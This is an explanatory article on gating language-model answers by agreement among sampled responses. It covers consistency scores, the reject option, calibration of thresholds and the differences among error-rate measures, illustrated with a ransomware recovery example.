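# Abstaining when sampled answers disagree, as a limit on wrong advice from language models

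## Abstaining when sampled answers disagree: the basic idea

A large language model is a program that generates text, and it can give different answers to the same question. Abstention on disagreement uses this variation. A system asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers. If they agree closely enough, the system gives one of them as advice or acts on it. If they don't, it withholds its advice and seeks more information or passes the question to a person. The purpose is to limit wrong advice in fields such as medicine, engineering and computer security, where a wrong answer can do far more harm than a late one.

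### Why one question can have several answers

A language model writes text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. The software can take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding and normally gives the same text on every run. It can also sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Each token depends on everything before it, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

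A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each token's score s by the temperature T, so that the token's probability is proportional to exp(s/T). If two tokens have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, those probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16 at a temperature of 0.5, and about 0.60 and 0.40 at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the typical range for drawing several reasoned answers to one question.

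Much of this variation is only in wording, but sometimes the substance differs too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible but false outputs hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination to both stages of training. The first stage fits the model to a large body of text, and some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could infer them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if the text contains no errors. The second stage adjusts the model's behaviour, and developers judge the result largely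 by benchmarks that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

This second cause is a reason to have something outside the model decide when to withhold an answer, since training has tended to discourage the model from withholding one itself. A more general reason comes from computability theory. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and others that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, and concludes that, if the proof is correct, the practical aim is to manage and disclose hallucinations.

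### An infected server

Decision support software recommends what to do, and a person usually reads the recommendation and decides. Developers can also connect the same model to software that carries out the recommendation, for instance by changing a firewall's rules. In both cases, the proposal is the answer or action that the system would give if it did not abstain. A human reader may catch a wrong proposal, but an automated system may carry it out unchecked. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, therefore suggest a low tolerance for hallucination in automated responses to cyberattacks and a higher one where the model only advises.

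In one of their test incidents, alerts from a small network indicate that a server is infected with CryptoDefense, ransomware that encrypts files so that its makers can demand payment, and that the server is contacting an outside machine the attacker controls. In the six-step recovery plan, the operator disconnects the server and blocks traffic to the attacker's machine, searches the network for other infected computers, makes a bit-for-bit copy of the server's disk as evidence, wipes the disk, upgrades the obsolete operating system on all the servers, and restores the data from a backup.

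Suppose a system samples three recommendations from a language model at each step. At the first step, the three are to unplug the server's network cable, to disable its port on the switch, and to block all of its traffic. They are worded differently, but each would cut the server off, so the system counts them as agreeing and puts one forward.

Two steps later the samples conflict. The three recommendations are to wipe the disk immediately, to copy it first, and to restore the backup onto the server as it stands. Wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the ransomware program and the encrypted files, which investigators will want to examine. The system abstains, withholding all three recommendations, including the one that was right. It could now try an action on a virtual replica of the network or ask a security expert, then use the result to draw new recommendations.

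The rule that produced both outcomes fits on one line:

> Act if the consistency score exceeds the consistency threshold; otherwise abstain.

The consistency score measures how far the candidates sampled for one question agree. The consistency threshold is a cut-off that the system's operator sets beforehand. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer, which for three samples can only be one third, two thirds or 1. Two matching samples out of three are then enough to pass a threshold of 0.5, but all three must match to pass a threshold of 0.8. Hammar and colleagues use a different score, which compares the model's predictions of how long recovery would take after each candidate action.

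The abstention rate is the share of questions on which the system withholds its proposal, and coverage is the share on which it acts. A system that acts on 150 of 200 questions has a coverage of 75% and an abstention rate of 25%. Any report of errors should also give one of these numbers, because a system that always abstains never gives wrong advice.

### The reject option

Letting a machine decline a case is an old idea. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out when a machine that reads printed characters should leave a character unnamed for further inspection. Later authors call this the reject option. The machine is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It rejects an input when the probability of the most likely class is below 1 − t, where t is a number the designer chooses. With t = 0.1, a smudge that is an 8 with probability 0.85 and a B with probability 0.15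 goes to a human.

One way to choose t is to compare the cost of an error with the cost of a manual check. Suppose a misread character costs ten times as much as a check, and a correct reading costs nothing. If the likeliest class has probability p, then accepting it costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, against 1 for the check, so the check is cheaper whenever p is below 0.9, which is the rule with t = 0.1. Chow's second paper on the subject, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived a general relation between the probability of error and the probability of rejection. For any given error rate, Chow's rule rejects as few inputs as possible, but this is guaranteed only when the machine has the exact probabilities rather than estimates from data.

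In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons a classifier can be unreliable on an input, ambiguity and novelty. An input is ambiguous when it falls where the classes overlap or where the model has the wrong form to separate them, and more training data may not help. It is novel when it is very unlike the training data. They also point out that a reject mechanism based on the classifier's own output depends heavily on how well that output measures confidence. Abstention on disagreement has the same dependence because its only evidence is the model's own output.

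Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the reject option to the large image classifiers of that time. They doubted that users in many applications could sensibly quantify how bad an error is compared with a rejection, and gave the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver. Their method instead lets the user set a tolerable error rate among the inputs that the classifier accepts. An algorithm then uses labelled examples to find a confidence threshold that meets this target while rejecting as few inputs as possible.

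On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their network was right about 93.5% of the time when it had to classify every image. With a target of at most 5% error, it classified 96% of the images, and with a target of at most 1%, it classified about 79%. On the larger ImageNet collection, they guaranteed 2% error at almost 60% coverage, counting the network as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. The guarantee had at most a 0.1% chance of failing. Image classifiers have improved a good deal since 2017, so these figures are now of historical interest.

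### Voting among samples

A classifier with a fixed list of classes gives each class a score, and it can abstain when the highest score falls below a threshold. A language model also assigns a probability to each answer it writes, but that probability depends heavily on the answer's length, and for long answers it indicates little about whether the answer is correct. Agreement among sampled answers can be used instead. This measure came from research with a different aim, getting more questions right.

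Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled 40 responses to each question and took the most common final answer, ignoring the reasoning, a method they named self-consistency. In one question, a cyclist named Henry stops twice on a 60-mile trip, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled responses reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Across GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised the model's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Like the image results, these results are old, and much stronger models have followed.

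Voting works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the example of a model that gets the right answer only 30% of the time. If no single wrong answer comes up more than, say, 10% of the time, the right one will still win with enough samples. But if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, it beats a right answer at 30%, and drawing more samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The guide also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, which cannot be true of questions where a wrong answer is the most common.

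For abstention, the more useful finding from Wang and colleagues is that, in additional experiments on GSM8K, the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy. They suggested treating low consistency as a sign of low confidence. The model's own probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were right, because after an adjustment for length they were nearly the same for all the sampled answers. Voting by itself does not use the level of agreement, since it always produces a winner, even if 40 samples are spread over a dozen answers and the winner has only six. Requiring the winner's share to reach a threshold adds a reject option.

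Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, combined the two ideas for open-ended questions. They sampled several responses, prompted the model to judge which of them matched, and withheld the answer when too few did. They set the threshold using questions with known answers. They acknowledged that no such method can detect when the model is completely sure of a wrong answer. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, explains that samples from one model are not independent because they come from the same training data, so a misconception that is common in that data can turn up in every sample.

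Applying the rule requires deciding how to measure disagreement, which error rate to bound, and how many extra samples and abstentions to accept. Disagreement is hard to measure because two recommendations can share no words and have the same effect, or differ in one word and contradict each other. A promise of "at most 5% wrong" is easy to misread. It could mean that the system acts wrongly on at most 5% of all questions, that at most 5% of its actions are wrong, or that it acts on at most 5% of wrong proposals, and a threshold that meets one of these targets may miss another. Each abstention uses up time, a test or an expert's attention, sometimes to hold back a proposal that was right.

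## How disagreement among samples is measured

A consistency score reduces several sampled candidates to one number. Researchers have defined it in different ways, and two scores can lead to opposite decisions on the same samples. Hammar and colleagues point out that their method of choosing a threshold (explained in a later section) works with any score. The promised limit on wrong actions therefore holds even with a poor score, but the system has to withhold more correct proposals to stay within it.

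### Counting the candidates that match

Suppose a system samples five recommendations for the infected server, three to copy its disk and two to wipe it. The plurality share is the fraction of samples that give the most common answer, here 3/5, or 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if the other two recommendations differed from each other, because it doesn't depend on how the minority splits.

A program can count identical numbers or multiple-choice letters directly, but it needs a test for whether two free-text answers match. The test that needs the least computation compares words. The F1 score of two texts is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the first text's words that appear in the second, and R is the share of the second text's words that appear in the first. "Copy the disk first" and "image the drive before anything else" mean the same but share only the word "the", so P is 1/4, R is 1/6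 and F1 is 0.2. "Copy the disk first" and "wipe the disk first" conflict but have an F1 of 0.75, so word overlap would treat them as the better match.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues instead use the language model to judge which responses match. For each response, they count the other responses that the model rates as similar enough to it, given the question. The response with the highest count becomes the proposal, and its count is the consistency score. In the example, each recommendation to copy the disk has two matches and each recommendation to wipe it has one, so the score is 2 out of a possible 4.

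Rating every pair takes a lot of computation, since five responses make 10 pairs and twenty make 190. It takes less to prompt the model once per response for the number of other responses that match it. If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to the token "3" and 0.4 to "2", the expected match count is 2.6. Expected counts allow finer thresholds than whole numbers do, but calculating them requires access to token probabilities. Taking the greedy answer as the proposal and counting only the samples that match it requires even less computation.

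Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, uses the whole pattern of agreement. The system sorts the samples into clusters, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If p_c is the share of samples in cluster c, the entropy is

> H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

It is 0 when all the samples fall into one cluster and ln N when all N of them differ. Five samples that split three to two have an entropy of 0.67. If the two in the minority also conflict with each other, the entropy rises to 0.95, although the plurality share is 0.6 in both cases. High entropy means low consistency, so the system abstains when the entropy is too high. (The original version weights the clusters by the model's own probabilities for the answers. Counting samples, as here, needs only the text.)

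With three samples, these refinements make no difference. The samples can all agree, split two to one, or all differ, which gives plurality shares of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, match counts of 2, 1 and 0, and entropies of 0, 0.64 and 1.10. All three scores rank these cases in the same order, so any threshold on one has an equivalent on the others, as long as they use the same test of whether two answers match. When samples are few, that test matters more than the formula. The test can also match one answer to two others that do not match each other. For example, a recommendation to disconnect the server and block the attacker's address may match both "disconnect the server" and "block the attacker's address". The combined recommendation then has a match count of 2, but a clustering program has to divide the three answers into separate groups.

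### Comparing predicted outcomes

The score that Hammar and colleagues use ignores the candidates' text and measures only how far the model's predictions of the remaining time spread:

> Consistency = exp(−(β/N) Σ (T_i − mean)²)

Here T_i is the predicted time remaining after candidate i, N is the number of candidates, and β is a positive constant that sets how fast the score falls as the predictions diverge. The score is 1 when the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they spread. In the experiments, N was 3, β was 0.9, and time was measured as the number of actions needed for recovery.

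Suppose the predictions are 5, 5 and 6 actions. Their mean is 5.33, the squared differences from the mean add up to 0.67, and the score is exp(−0.3 × 0.67), or 0.82. Predictions of 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 6 and squared differences that add up to 8, so the score is exp(−2.4), or 0.09.

The experiments used a threshold of 0.9, which a set passes only if its squared differences add up to less than about 0.35. With whole-number predictions, the smallest possible sum above zero is 0.67, as with 5, 5 and 6, so a set passes only if all three predictions are identical. Every threshold from 0.82 up to just below 1 has the same effect. When the system acts, it chooses the candidate with the shortest predicted time and breaks ties at random. Since every passing set of whole-number predictions is a three-way tie, the system then chooses among the three candidates at random.

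In one of the paper's own examples, a suspected attack on a database, the model recommends isolating the server, blocking the attacker's address and updating the firewall rules, with predicted times of 10, 12 and 11. The paper presents these as similar estimates for three effective actions, but their score is about 0.55, well below the required 0.9.

The score also depends on the unit of time. If each action takes two hours, predictions of 5, 5 and 6 actions become 10, 10 and 12 hours, and the score drops from 0.82 to 0.45 even though the predictions are equivalent. An operator who applies the method to a new task therefore has to choose β again.

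### Cases on which the scores differ

The table applies the four scores to three candidates at a time. The plurality share counts only identically worded answers, while the match count and the entropy compare the answers' meanings.

| Three candidates and their predicted times | Plurality share | Match count | Semantic entropy | Dispersion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action in three wordings; 5, 5, 5 | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
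| Three different actions that would all work; 5, 5, 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Three incompatible actions; 5, 5, 5 | 1/3 | 0 | 1.10 | 1 |
| One action in identical words; 4, 6, 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.09 |

If only identical wording counts as agreement, paraphrases count as disagreement, and a system that used this measure on free text would abstain almost all the time. Matching by meaning fixes this but still counts equally good alternatives as disagreement. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give the example of a request to name a European capital, to which "London" and "Paris" are both right answers. They suggest counting two responses as a match if they are equally correct, which would raise the match count in the second row from 0 to 2. However, the same model may have to judge whether the responses are equally correct. If it wrongly treats wiping a disk before copying it as acceptable, it may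 also rate wiping first and copying first as equally good.

Dispersion handles the second row well, since it does not matter which of three equally effective actions the system picks. But it gives the same perfect score to the incompatible actions in the third row. If the model predicts five more actions whether the operator wipes the server's disk now, copies it first or restores the backup onto it, the system picks one of the three at random. It may pick wiping the disk, which destroys the evidence. Hammar and colleagues allow the score to include extra constraints that an operator can state. A rule that evidence must survive would help here, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

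The fourth row shows the opposite failure, where the candidates are identical but the model's forecasts are noisy. Dispersion also lowers the score when one candidate is much better than the rest. Predictions of 3, 8 and 8 give a score below 0.01, so the system abstains even if the first action would save five steps. For security planning, a combined test could require similar predicted times as well as candidates that either match in meaning or pass an explicit check for conflicts. It would catch more of these cases than either part alone, but it would also abstain more often.

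### Token probabilities and reworded prompts

Agreement among samples depends on the model's token probabilities, but those give the probability of one exact text, while agreement measures how often the model gives the same answer in any wording. Suppose a model writes "Paris" with probability 0.5 and "The capital is Paris" with probability 0.4. The model then answers Paris 90% of the time, which can be estimated by sampling several answers and matching them by meaning.

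Scores based on agreement have the clearest advantage over scores based on token probabilities when answers are long. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested both on Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023. The two performed about equally well on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. On Temporal Sequences, where responses can be long, the agreement scores led to considerably fewer abstentions. Some providers also withhold token probabilities. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, could use them for only one of the three models in their main comparison.

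An estimate of disagreement from a few samples is rough, and it depends on the temperature. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, three samples all agree with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³, or 37%. At a temperature of 0.5 the figure is 61%, and at 2 it is 28%. The model would therefore pass a unanimity test on this question more than twice as often at 0.5 as at 2, so an operator who changes the temperature needs a new threshold.

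Answers can also disagree when the question is reworded, even without random sampling. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, asked nine models 1,433 questions that each require several facts, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. They asked each question directly, then with a list of its component questions, and then as a series of separate prompts (the founding members, their capitals, the northernmost of these). Eight of the models used greedy decoding, so any change in their answers came from the change in prompt. Even for the most accurate models, agreement between prompts reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, the hardest of the six question sets.

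Their system abstains when the direct answer differs from the one reached in steps. It detected wrong answers better than the standard measures of uncertainty they compared it with, including by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. They also report that, in some measurements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, correct direct answers that matched the stepwise answer outnumbered those that didn't by more than 50 to 1. That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model whose two answers matched 98% of the time, whether or not the direct answer was right, would have a ratio of 49 to 1. The researchers also checked every list of component questions by hand, which is help a deployed system would not have.

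### Stated confidence and instructions to abstain

Instead of sampling, an operator could ask the model how confident it is and tell it to abstain when a mistake would be serious. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this. Under the scoring rule stated in their prompts, a right answer gained one point, abstaining gained nothing, and a wrong answer lost up to 100 points. If p is the probability of being right and k is the penalty, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds k/(1 + k). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure at a penalty of 1, 91% sure at a penalty of 10, and 99% sure at a penalty of 100.

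The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence barely changed. Explicitly telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 91% at penalties of 10 and above, and only 15% of its decisions matched the rule.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the rule outside the models, withholding any answer whose stated confidence was below k/(1 + k). All ten models' exam scores improved. After scaling for the size of the penalty, GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to just below zero, and the smallest gain was 0.31. But every average was still negative, and so worse than the zero a system would score by never answering. The models' stated confidence was too high for the rule to work without correction, so a gate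 based on stated confidence needs calibration on labelled cases, just as one based on agreement does.

However, prompts can change how often a model abstains. Zong and colleagues used a prompt with a scoring rule that gave one point for a right answer, deducted one for a wrong answer, and gave 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, the share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 53.3% to 35.5%. Releasing the same number of answers, chosen by highest stated confidence, gave a slightly lower error rate for this model, 32.3%. On average across three models, though, the prompt was better at withholding wrong answers while keeping right ones.

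The reward for abstaining had a stronger effect than anything else in the prompt. This may be why their results differ from those of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, who gave no reward for abstaining and varied only the penalty for an error. The size of the effect is hard to predict in either case. When Zong and colleagues simply told the models to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini still answered 29% of the questions, while the small model Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

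Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared an instruction to abstain with an external gate on 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten of the questions could be answered from the text supplied with them. On the other 40, the system was supposed to abstain, for instance because the text was irrelevant or two sources contradicted each other. The gate averaged three numbers between 0 and 1: the fraction of three samples that gave the most common answer, the overlap between the answers to the question and to a paraphrase, and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text. It blocked the answer if the average was below 0.45.

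The instruction worked better than the gate. With neither safeguard, GPT-4o answered when it should have abstained on 30% of the 50 questions. The gate alone reduced this to 18%, and the instruction alone reduced it to zero. The weaker GPT-3.5-turbo made this error on 50% of questions with neither safeguard, 24% with the gate, 6% with the instruction and 4% with both. However, the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstain on one of the ten answerable questions, while the gate let all ten through. The gate failed most often when sources conflicted. GPT-4o picked one source's answer and repeated it across samples, so the gate passed seven of these ten questions. A later section covers such self-consistent errors.

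In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and counted any answer as a failure, even a true one. When instructed to abstain, GPT-3.5-turbo did so on only 62 of them, while the gate blocked at least 98 for every model. This is poor evidence that measuring disagreement works, because without a text the third number is always zero. The gate would then block even three identical answers unless their overlap with the answer to the paraphrase reached 0.35.

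The instruction probably worked well on the 50 questions because the reason to abstain was usually visible in the prompt. In the experiments with penalties, the models had to judge their own knowledge and did so badly. Unlike an instruction, an external gate also has a threshold that the operator can calibrate from past errors.

### How often current models contradict themselves

All this assumes that models still give different answers to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports recent figures for 18 models, each run six times on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It uses the six runs to estimate the probability that at least one of four answers is right and the probability that all four are. The table below covers models at high or maximum reasoning effort,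 and its other two columns are calculated from these probabilities by subtraction.

| Model | All four right | Some right, some wrong | All four wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.5% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 93.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.5% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 60.9% | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 52.6% | 31.0% | 16.4% |

If a model gives both right and wrong answers to a question, the answers always disagree, and a good score could detect that. Four wrong answers may also disagree, but they may all be the same. The two small models at the bottom of the table often give a mixture of right and wrong answers, so sampling a question four times would expose many of their errors. GPT-6.2 Astra almost never gives a mixture. Nearly all of its errors come on questions it gets wrong every time, and disagreement could reveal those errors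 only if the wrong answers varied.

Reasoning effort changes how often a model gives both right and wrong answers to the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra does so on 7.2% of questions at low effort and 0.4% at its highest setting, while the share of questions it gets wrong all four times is 2.1% at both. The extra reasoning removed errors that repeated sampling could have exposed and left the persistent ones. A threshold that works for a model at one setting may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors at another.

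These rates do not apply to ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and more than half of the questions include an image. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The table also counts refusals and unfinished responses as wrong, which slightly lowers the figures for Claude Fable 5.2.

Answers to everyday questions can also change from one day to the next. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. Its staff assessed the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many of the answers were accurate, and only a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model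 abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Other recurring faults were outdated information and rules from one part of the United Kingdom presented as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can repeat these mistakes every day without contradicting itself.

A chatbot's answers can change between days because its sources change, as well as through random sampling. In the first five months of another trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about false claims circulating online. Some chatbots gave correct answers days later, often citing the charity's fact checks. Their sources had changed in the meantime, so several samples drawn on the first day could all have given the same wrong answer.

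## Wrong actions and three ways to count them

To limit wrong advice, people must first agree on what counts as wrong, label past cases accordingly, and decide what the limit is a percentage of. A system that acts on only 5% of its wrong proposals can still be wrong in more than a quarter of its actions.

### Wrong answers

For question answering, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count a proposal as wrong if it does not match a reference answer, one already recorded as right. Deciding whether two texts match is as hard here as when comparing samples. They checked several matching tests by hand on 100 responses from each of two question sets. Word overlap made no errors on the short answers of TriviaQA. On the longer answers of Temporal Sequences, the F1 score was wrong on 45 responses, and the share of the reference's words found in the response was wrong on 13. A language model that rated similarity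 from 1 to 10 was wrong on four.

These mistakes affect any error rate that relies on the labels. A test that accepts wrong answers makes a system look safer than it is, and one that rejects right answers makes it look less safe. For Temporal Sequences, they calculate that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points on average, so a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate of 10%.

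Matching answers to a reference also assumes that the question has an answer. If someone asks which patch fixes a flaw that a program doesn't have, any patch the model names is wrong, but there may be no reference answer to compare it with. For this reason, *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the question can be answered.

### Wrong actions

A recovery plan can reach the same end by many routes, so a single reference answer for each step would reject good alternatives. Hammar and colleagues judge an action by the progress it makes. They call it hallucinated if it does not reduce the expected time remaining to complete the task:

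> E[time remaining after the action] ≥ E[time remaining before it]

Both sides of the comparison assume that the operator chooses every later action optimally. One of the paper's examples of a wrong action is patching a vulnerability that does not exist, which leaves the remaining recovery time unchanged. Another is shutting down a component unrelated to the incident, which lengthens the recovery because someone has to bring the component back.

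The definition counts a harmless but useless step the same as a destructive one. If an operator has searched the network thoroughly and searches it again, the remaining time stays the same, so the second search counts as a hallucinated action. This is partly reasonable, because ransomware can spread while people repeat themselves. But two systems with the same rate of wrong actions could do very different amounts of damage, so an operator who cares mainly about damage should also record how severe each error is. Hammar and colleagues also use a wider category, ineffective actions, which adds actions that include unnecessary steps. For example, disconnecting the infected server and restarting all the healthy ones might be ineffective without being hallucinated.

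A step that helps on average can still risk disaster. Suppose five actions remain, and the operator could save time by restoring a backup without testing it. There is a 95% chance that this leaves two actions and a 5% chance that it corrupts other data and leaves 30. The mean number of remaining actions is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.4, which is below five, so the action does not count as hallucinated. It also looks better than a safe action that leaves four.

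If the damage were permanent, the definition would instead reject the gamble. No number of actions could complete the task after such damage, so the expected time would be infinite however small the chance of damage. For the same reason, the definition would reject any action with a one-in-a-billion chance of permanent loss. A separate limit on the probability of severe harm would handle both cases better. Hammar and colleagues accept that recovery time cannot capture everything and suggest adding measures for an organisation's attitude to risk and its need to keep services running.

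Slow but necessary steps are easier to classify. Copying the infected server's disk may take hours, but preserving evidence is one of the six conditions that Hammar and colleagues set for a complete recovery. The copy reduces the number of remaining actions from four to three, so it is progress. Wiping the disk first makes the condition impossible to meet, so it is a wrong action. Without that condition, the copy would be useless and the wipe would be progress. The definition's accuracy therefore depends on the list of conditions for finishing the task.

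Counting time in actions rather than hours leaves out how long each action takes. A slow and a fast way of isolating a server each count as one action, although Hammar and colleagues note that a few minutes' delay can let ransomware encrypt more systems or spread.

Investigative steps are easy to mislabel. A search of the network may find three more infected computers and make the recovery look longer than before. The search was still a good step, because the definition averages over everything it might have found, but someone who labels it after seeing the result could easily mark it as wrong.

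The definition works well for tasks with several right answers. Unplugging the infected server and blocking all its traffic both shorten the recovery, so both count as right. The definition is also lenient, since an action that cuts the expected recovery time from 5 to 4.9 counts as right even if another would have cut it to 4.

Nobody can observe the expected time under optimal later choices, so people have to judge it. Hammar and colleagues built their calibration set by giving the model example incidents and checking by hand which of its actions were hallucinations. Any rate calculated from such labels depends on those judgements.

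### Pass rate, joint error rate and selective risk

Once people have labelled the proposals, there are three ways to express how often the system acts wrongly. Each divides the number of wrong proposals that the system acts on by a different total:

- The pass rate of wrong proposals divides it by the number of wrong proposals. It is the probability that the system acts, given that its proposal is wrong.
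- The joint error rate divides it by the number of all proposals. It is the probability that the system acts and is wrong.
- The selective risk divides it by the number of actions. It is the probability that the system is wrong, given that it acts.

The table shows two systems that each make 1,000 proposals. In both, the same fraction of the wrong proposals passes the threshold. In case A, 200 proposals are wrong and half of the right ones pass. In case B, 600 are wrong and a fifth of the right ones pass.

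| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals acted on | 10 of 200 | 30 of 600 |
| Right proposals acted on | 400 of 800 | 80 of 400 |
| Coverage | 41% | 11% |
| Pass rate of wrong proposals | 5% | 5% |
| Joint error rate | 1% | 3% |
| Selective risk | 10 of 410, or 2.4% | 30 of 110, or 27% |

To link the rates, let w be the share of proposals that are wrong, p the pass rate of wrong proposals, C the coverage, J the joint error rate and S the selective risk. A wrong action requires a wrong proposal that passes, so J = w × p. It is also an action that turns out to be wrong, so J = C × S. Therefore

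> w × p = J = C × S

Any one of the three rates, together with w and C, determines the other two. In case B, 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and dividing that by the coverage of 0.11 gives 0.27.

Coverage itself depends on q, the pass rate of right proposals, because C = wp + (1 − w)q. Substituting this into S = wp/C and rearranging gives the odds that an action is wrong:

> S/(1 − S) = w/(1 − w) × p/q

The odds are 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 in case A and 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 in case B, which is 15 times as high. The larger share of wrong proposals multiplies the odds by 6, and the lower pass rate of right ones multiplies them by 2.5. If half of the right proposals had passed in case B, as in case A, 30 of 230 actions (13%) would have been wrong.

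If right and wrong proposals pass equally often, p/q in the formula is 1 and S equals w, so the system's actions are wrong as often as its proposals were. *Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstention makes the remaining answers more accurate only at thresholds where right answers pass more often than wrong ones.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured how much the share of wrong proposals matters when software screens email for phishing. A proposal is a decision to flag an email, and it is wrong if the email is legitimate. Their best classifier flagged 0.6% of legitimate emails. In a test set where about half the emails were phishing or spam, only 0.6% of the flagged emails were legitimate. When they kept the same classifier and threshold but reduced the share of phishing and spam to 2%, closer to a real inbox, about 22% of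 the flagged emails were legitimate.

Since w and C cannot exceed 1, the joint error rate is never higher than either of the other two rates, so a 5% limit on either one also limits the joint error rate to 5%. But a 5% limit on the joint error rate does not limit both of the others to 5%. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and never abstains has a joint error rate and a selective risk of 5%, but all of its wrong proposals pass.

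### What the published guarantees bound

Hammar and colleagues limit how often wrong proposals pass, setting the limit at 5% in their experiments. They set the threshold using only past cases where the proposal was wrong, so the limit applies to a new case where the proposal is also wrong. Those past cases contain no information about how often the model is wrong or how often its right proposals pass, so they cannot show what share of the system's actions will be wrong.

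The researchers use the name "hallucination probability" for both the bounded quantity and another rate. When they removed abstention from their system, the average hallucination probability rose from 2% to 6%. Without abstention, every wrong proposal passes, so the pass rate for wrong proposals would be 100%. The 2% and 6% must therefore be shares of a larger group of actions, so the 2% does not directly test the 5% limit.

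*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) also controls the pass rate of wrong answers. This is its Type I error, the probability of classifying a hallucination as truthful.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues bound the joint error rate. Their loss is 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains, and they limit the average loss over all questions. But they describe this risk as "the expected proportion of unfiltered hallucinations in the responses", which a reader could easily mistake for selective risk.

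Gu and colleagues bound the same quantity, which they call the confident-error rate. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, their system abstained on fewer than 5% of the problems and got 90.1% of its answers right. Its selective risk was therefore 9.9%, and its joint error rate was at least 9.4%. The two rates are close because coverage was high, and they differ more as coverage falls.

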